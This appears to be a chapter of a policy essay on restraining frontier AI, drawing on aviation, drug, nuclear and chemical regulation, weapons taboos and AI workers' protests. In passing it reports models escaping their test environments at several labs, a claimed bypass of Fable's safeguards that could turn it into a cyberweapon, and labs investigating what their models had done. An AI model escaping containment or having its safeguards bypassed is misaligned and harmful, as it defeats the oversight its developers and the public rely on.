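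In September 2020, the US House transportation committee's report on the Boeing 737 MAX blamed production pressure, false assumptions about pilots, concealment by Boeing and the conflict of interest of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. A review by ten aviation authorities had already found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to assess it independently. Certification wasn't the only failure, since Indonesian investigators also blamed faulty maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades while flying became very safe. Delegation seems to have failed here because the FAA let Boeing decide which changes were important enough to mention.

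The threat of liability didn't prevent the crashes either, although Boeing could afford to pay. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, of which only $243.6 million was a fine, and the 20-month grounding cost it roughly $20 billion. Losses this large would deter managers who expected a crash, but Boeing's managers apparently didn't expect one, and the competition from Airbus was immediate. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, and a jury acquitted him.

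### How licensing goes wrong

Boeing's influence extended beyond individual certificates to the law itself. In October 2018, weeks before the first MAX crash, Congress passed a law that manufacturers had lobbied for, which encouraged the FAA to delegate more. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. By then the FAA had taken back the job of inspecting and certifying each new MAX, but it returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

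Career incentives can also lead to regulatory capture. In 1995 the FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label saying that its slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, had no good trial evidence for this. The official who oversaw the review later took a job at Purdue. An official who hopes to work in an industry has a reason not to offend it, though the later job doesn't prove there was a bargain in this case.

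Licensing may protect large firms as well as patients. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990) found that after Congress began to require proof that drugs work, in 1962, research productivity fell mainly at small drug companies, and the largest companies gained sales because competition weakened. New kinds of product also wait longer for approval. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34% longer in FDA review than the second, probably because the agency hadn't yet worked out what evidence to ask for.

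Strict review can push products to places with laxer rules. Many medical devices used to reach European patients first, because Europe generally required less clinical evidence than the FDA. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new devices approved in Europe. Of those sold there first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. Makers of riskier devices may have chosen the easier regulator, so weaker review may not explain all of the difference.

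### The cost of saying no

Critics of licensing worry more about good products that arrive late or never. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a public inquiry, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know whom to blame. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to 16 a year after it, and argued that the lost benefits far outweighed the money saved by not buying useless drugs. Part of the fall had other causes, since research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser.

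Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the extra speed saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the new deadlines had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed this finding.

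The case for caution rests largely on thalidomide, a sedative that injured about 10,000 babies worldwide around 1960. The United States had very few cases because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. The value of caution depends on how large and how reversible the harm could be, so even strong evidence that licensing is too slow for most drugs would not settle how to treat a product that could cause a global disaster.

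### What AI law requires so far

By Shavell's tests, frontier AI needs both licensing and liability. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. Other tests favour licensing, because a pandemic started with a model's help could cost more than any company is worth, and victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attackers used.

No major law yet requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require them to assess and report risks. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter system in which outsiders would check developers' work.

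| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the main duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁵ operations, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| Testing | Developer tests for serious risks | Developer follows a safety framework it writes itself | Developer tests for four risks, and an outside evaluator reviews its findings |
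| Power to stop a model | The European Commission can restrict or recall it | None | Several options, including a ban on further releases |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Rises with global revenue |

Enforcement of both laws is recent. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale in August 2025 into compliance. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The following month a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards the company had promised in its own framework, which OpenAI denied. Even if the state caught every violation, a fine of $1 million would deter only firms that stood to gain less than that from breaking the law. The fine is at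 most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any firm with the full set of duties.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. This could be because companies have a lot of influence over the rules, or because legislators were unsure what to require and copied the best practice they could find.

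Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could speed up any of these. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator could see the unredacted report, question the company and publish disagreements. Agencies could rate evaluators and assign them at random to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. This would avoid the conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

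The 737 MAX suggests a weakness in one of the framework's options, which tries to prevent abuse of power by barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency could step in only if the paperwork was missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or the developer's or evaluator's report found a significant danger. If both reports missed a danger that the agency's own staff had noticed, the agency could not step in.

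Anthropic also concedes that a mature profession of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan for federal rules because its main requirements, such as audits and tests for severe risks, depend on preparatory steps that the plan doesn't spell out. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Under that definition, a duty that applied only on deployment would miss a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research.

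### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei's essay called for a legal power to block unsafe models, the US government blocked two Anthropic models without such a power. The Commerce Department sent the company a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours of receiving the letter.

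The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) counters that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argues that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop releases of new frontier models.

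The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it tell an individual company that it needs a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both are an awkward fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but not the weights or code. The department had long treated remote use of software as a service outside the export rules, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the rules to cover it. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models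 on a model's answers, so access gives away part of the technology. Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, at least for the weights and for dangerous outputs, but says that a ban on all foreign access depends on whether the safeguards really were inadequate.

On 23 June a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious use (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

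The order was faster than any drug recall, and it shows that a government can stop a commercial model within hours. It met the other conditions for restraining a whole industry less well. It applied to one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rivals with similar abilities. The evidence was secret, and the restriction lasted 18 days. OpenAI then limited its own GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes this arrangement as part of an ad hoc system. An executive order of 2 June had offered only a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access for up to 30 days. Developers under this system can't know what standard to meet, so they have less reason to invest in meeting one.

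### Bills, and who writes them

Congress hasn't set a standard. A bill to require reviews failed to advance in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the same day the White House announced voluntary commitments instead.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic's June framework had suggested exploring licences for evaluators and had listed court enforcement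 as one option among several, so the draft was close to the lightest version of that framework. Imminent danger is also hard to prove for a new technology, as Boeing's critics could hardly have proved it before the first crash.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes much further. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress across the whole frontier. Companies would assess each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and the government could stop its training as well as its release. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his argument that self-regulation can't be enough because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

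Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as close to a licence to train. An agency would block models that reached certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers for making models safer. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, but Parekh notes that the essay proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. The trap makes this gap easy to understand, since a firm that waits three months alone gives its rivals that time to gain on it.

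The essay also opposes broad federal limits on state laws and, like Shavell, says that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability is not enough on its own.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. One objection is that the company would benefit from them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that critics would accuse it of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules. The history of drug regulation gives some support to the suspicion that strict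 rules would protect Anthropic from competition. The framework's thresholds weaken that suspicion because they exempt small firms entirely, although a new competitor would face the full cost of compliance as soon as it became a serious rival. A company can also gain from a rule that the public needs, as the makers of CFC substitutes did from the Montreal Protocol. The October draft is a better reason for concern because it shows how much an essay's proposal can weaken when it is turned into a bill.

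Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Of the experts Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a presidential veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

### Going to court before the harm

Ordinary liability already applies to AI. Families have sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI over teenagers' suicides, and Character.AI agreed to settle several cases in January 2026. Such companies can easily pay damages for harms of this size, so liability can give them a reason to be careful, but it would come too late for a catastrophe.

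On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

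An order like that would cover five leading American developers, more than the June export order did, but none of their Chinese competitors. A judge would also have to decide whether a technology is too dangerous to build, without the specialist staff that the FDA and FAA have. Even a losing case could produce useful evidence if it gets far enough that each side must hand over documents. Lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s uncovered millions of pages of internal records, including research on the dangers of smoking that the companies had kept from regulators for decades.

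## Professional ethics and stigma

A company that wants to skip a safety step needs employees who are willing to skip it, and some may refuse. Their refusal doesn't depend on a statute, so it could restrain AI developers where Congress hasn't acted. Generals and scientists have sometimes chosen not to use a weapon or run an experiment even though no court could have stopped them.

### How a norm works without a court

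In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people follow if they believe most others in their group follow it. They must also believe that most others think they should follow it and may disapprove if they don't. This differs from a personal moral rule, which someone keeps whatever other people do.

Disapproval can make compliance the better choice in the five-firm example. Suppose every complying firm shuns any firm that skips the safety step, and each shunning lowers the offender's payoff by 0.6. If all four rivals comply, the net gain from skipping is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the firm complies. If one rival has already skipped, only three would shun the firm, and the net gain is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The norm has turned the trap into an assurance game, but a single defection can lead the other firms to skip too. If rivalry raises the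 net gain before shunning from 2 to 7, each shunning must lower the payoff by at least 1.75 to deter skipping, even when all four rivals comply.

In an experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009), people divided money with a stranger. When participants thought others did one thing but approved of another, they mostly did what they thought others did. A code of ethics that everyone praises but few people follow is therefore unlikely to restrain anyone.

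Medicine and some other professions add a licence that a member can lose. Conscience, the disapproval of colleagues and formal discipline may each stop a doctor from falsifying a record, but they fail in different ways. Conscience works even in secret, but an employer can give the job to someone with fewer scruples. Colleagues can influence a person who has no scruples, if they find out and care. A licensing board can end a career, but it depends on someone reporting the offence. In a 2007 survey of American doctors by Eric Campbell and others, 96% agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who had encountered such a colleague had not reported them.

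### Weapons that armies leave unused

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and a 1925 treaty banned its use. The main powers in Europe held large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them on the battlefield. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this restraint, since bombing cities also invited retaliation and governments did it anyway. Officers who thought gas was illegitimate had also done little to prepare for using it, so the stigma made it less useful.

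The clearest sign that stigma mattered is American restraint towards Japan. Franklin Roosevelt ruled out using gas first, and kept to that policy in 1945, when Japan could hardly have retaliated against American cities. Other cases suggest that deterrence mattered too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and most of the victims could not retaliate in kind. The taboo was also narrow, since Nazi Germany did not use its nerve gas on the battlefield but murdered more than a million people in gas chambers.

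Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines wars in which the United States fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons. American leaders used atomic bombs in 1945 with little sense of a special prohibition, but did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. Her most persuasive evidence comes from officials who disliked the constraint. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They would probably not have discussed this if the taboo had no effect. Military reasons also mattered. Planners worried about the Soviet response, and a study for the Pentagon during the Vietnam War found that using nuclear weapons there would bring little advantage.

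If leaders avoid using nuclear weapons because voters would be horrified, surveys should show that horror. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb, then chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. About 19% preferred it when the conventional strike was equally likely to work, 39% when the conventional strike's chance was 70%, and 51% when it was 45%. Most people who avoided nuclear weapons were apparently weighing results, which a true taboo would rule out.

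A second experiment, which Sagan and Valentino published in 2017, involved many more civilian deaths. In its scenario, the United States was fighting a war that Iran had started, and could either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% when it would kill 2 million. Support rose to about 67% when the alternative to the invasion was a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000, so some aversion to nuclear weapons themselves remained.

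These answers don't refute Tannenwald, because respondents risked nothing and heard none of the arguments that a real crisis would bring. But they suggest that public opinion alone is unlikely to stop a determined president. The taboo probably depends more on officials, officers and allied governments, a smaller group that could change its mind faster.

### What scientists agreed not to do

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers seem to have complied. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.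 In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding.

Nobody can show that the moratorium prevented an accident. The risks later looked smaller than Berg had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules. But the moratorium did show that a whole field could stop for several months without a law. Conditions were unusually good, since the field was small, most laboratories relied on public funds and there was little commercial reward yet. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene broke the rules by using a piece of DNA the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. Senators questioned its leaders, but the breach did their careers little harm.

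The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The Soviet weapons programme later used the new methods in secret. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier an international summit had called such a step irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. Many laboratories had the tools by then, and He Jiankui is the only researcher known to have gone ahead in those years, so the norm probably restrained others.

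Stigma failed to stop He Jiankui because he hid the work and someone forged an ethics committee's approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans. Some told him they disapproved, but none spoke out publicly, much like the doctors who didn't report their colleagues. Condemnation came within hours of the announcement, but the twins had already been born. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. The heaviest penalty thus came from a licensing law. The reaction may have deterred imitators. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019, later said he would wait for official permission.

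### AI workers speak up

AI engineers and researchers do not need a licence to practise, so no professional board can strike them off for training a dangerous model. Professional ethics in AI therefore depend on conscience and the opinion of colleagues. AI workers do have some bargaining power, because their skills are scarce and rival employers want to hire them.

In late July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives the text, counts 1,224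 signatures, and stresses that the petition asks for preparation, not a slowdown now. It also quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.

Signing took little defiance, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed and their companies endorsed the petition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the petition's wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In Bicchieri's terms, workers could learn from the petition that many of their peers at rival firms shared their worry, but not that anyone had slowed down.

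Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in early September with a public post that accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He described Anthropic's staff as well aware of the danger but "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Two of the company's senior safety researchers backed parts of his account, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

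Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all reacted by saying that AI development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and continuing access inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

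The order of events makes it hard to credit Coxon with much of this. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said in August that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the companies. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that by 19 August OpenAI had added safety practices and slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks. Pachocki called for voluntary slowing and binding rules one day before Coxon's post, or two days before by some accounts. OpenAI's share offering had already slipped towards 2027. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the commentator Ball (2026) notes that Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI that helps to build better AI and to the Hugging Face attack.

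Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described an earlier wave of warnings, in February, that hardly registered in Washington. OpenAI closed its mission alignment team at about the same time. By September, though, the incidents had given employees something concrete to point to. Coxon's post, which passed 115 million views, probably affected when the company heads spoke and how many people listened. The petition may have done more, since Nolan reports that both companies paused some training partly in response to it, while they investigated what their models had done. But the pauses were limited, and on 28 August, a month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

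By November the doubts had spread to the companies' own unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, some wanted to stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security and might hold back again, even to its own disadvantage. The sources' accounts can establish that the argument is going on, but not how many employees are on each side.

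### Disapproval from the mathematicians

Unlike company staff, mathematicians mostly don't depend on the firms they criticise, so their protest shows what disapproval from outside can do. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which is reproduced in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argued that a solution matters because of the understanding it brings, and that companies were rushing to announce solutions without proper explanation or credit to earlier work. Alexander's essay describes the same pattern.

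Hairer (2026) reports in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by 22 September. After OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, they instead formed an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company. Hairer, a member, acknowledged that companies could ignore the group's advice.

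AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For companies that do it anyway, it recommends citing related work, writing proofs in a readable style, depositing them in independent archives, revealing the prompts and costs, reporting how many similar problems the model failed to solve, and helping to pay for the work of understanding the results.

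A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released over 700 files at once. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 sets of results, according to 吕's *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and publishing the number of attempts is consistent with that advice. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the papers she read full of baffling constructions and citations. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the pledge ten days after the release.

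The protest seems to have changed how one company released its results and persuaded it to spend some money, but it did not end the contest. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all. Companies competing to show whose model is strongest probably gain more from the publicity of such a proof than from the approval of academic mathematicians.

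### How competition weakens these norms

When one person or company refuses work, another can take it on. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Around the same time, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their employers to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

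Resignations can also leave a firm less careful. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to skipping a safety test. If ten of them resign and the company replaces them with ten typical researchers, three of whom would object, the number of objectors falls to 23. A threat to resign avoids this problem if enough people make it together and the company believes them.

The largest such threat at an AI company had the opposite aim. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. Many employees may have trusted him more than the board, but they were also waiting for a share sale that the dispute had put at risk. Pay in shares gives workers a personal stake in winning the race. OpenAI's exit agreements had also let it cancel the shares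 of former staff who criticised it, a term it dropped in 2024 after reporters revealed it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Giving them up makes his warning more credible, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. The loss also helps explain why few people follow his example.

Secrecy protects a firm from outside disapproval, as it protected He Jiankui until he chose to speak. Some insiders in Mills's report favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would reduce the danger of customers misusing them, but colleagues elsewhere would know less about what to object to. In its reply to Axios, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

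A person shunned by one community may find approval in another. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections won't age well, because ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. According to the group's announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), members of the AHM pledge not to work for AI companies at all. The pledge is a clear signal, but it also means that AI companies will hire mathematicians who don't share the AHM's norms. Within the industry, Mowshowitz noticed that the July petition had strong support at Anthropic and conspicuously little at Musk's SpaceX. No large group of Chinese developers signed it either.

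Norms are also weakest just after others have broken them. An 1899 declaration had banned shells that spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than shells, which kept to the letter of the ban. Britain condemned the attack and used chlorine itself five months later. Norms against AI accidents could weaken in the same way. By August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models that escaped from their test environments. An escape that would once have disgraced a company is harder to hold against it when its main rivals have had one too.

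## Industry self-regulation and voluntary pledges

Firms that want common restraint without a law can agree on their own rules and promise to follow them, and they sometimes check each other's compliance. The people who write these rules know the technology and can act in weeks where a legislature might take years, but they work for the firms that would gain by breaking the rules. The American nuclear and chemical industries both tried self-regulation in the 1980s, each after a disaster, and the chemical scheme did much worse.

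### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and threatened every company that ran a reactor. By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American nuclear operator joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because another bad accident at any plant could have ruined all the companies.

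Roughly every two years, INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other operators spend about two weeks at each plant. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare, which embarrasses those whose plants rank lowest.

The operators' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and charges higher premiums for poor grades. Federal law gives operators a further financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, now up to about $160 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up these incentives with its power to close a plant.

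The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, was much more persuasive at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania once the government regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that management's recovery plan was inadequate, and the chairman and the president soon left.

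The average American reactor produced 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram attribute part of the later gain in output to deregulation and mergers. Since every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members. INPO has also missed serious problems. Neither it nor the NRC noticed acid damage to the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that the acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick.

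Unlike AI companies, most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies with prices set by state regulators, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run its reactor safely.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. In 1985 Canadian chemical makers started a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the early years members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

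Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government, from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to be large firms in polluting sectors, so comparing emissions directly would have been unfair to them. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of the same size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

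By King and Lenox's measure, dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but they found no sign that membership sped this up, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms with bad records have the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, and they have little reason to change if no member can be expelled.

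Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which firms join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every hundred plants. The difference may arise because an explosion at one company makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while slightly higher routine emissions mostly go unnoticed. The American association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s.

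### What AI companies promise

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The company promised that if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, it would not train or release the model without specified safeguards. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the idea and that governments would later turn it into law.

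Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's policy within months, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such a framework. The policy also led Anthropic to build filters against weapons-related requests, which it switched on in May 2025.

But the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low. Laboratory trials might show that the risk is high, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the trials finish. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable states.

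Competition can also weaken voluntary pledges, and companies have written this possibility into their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, and that the same update made tests for disinformation voluntary.

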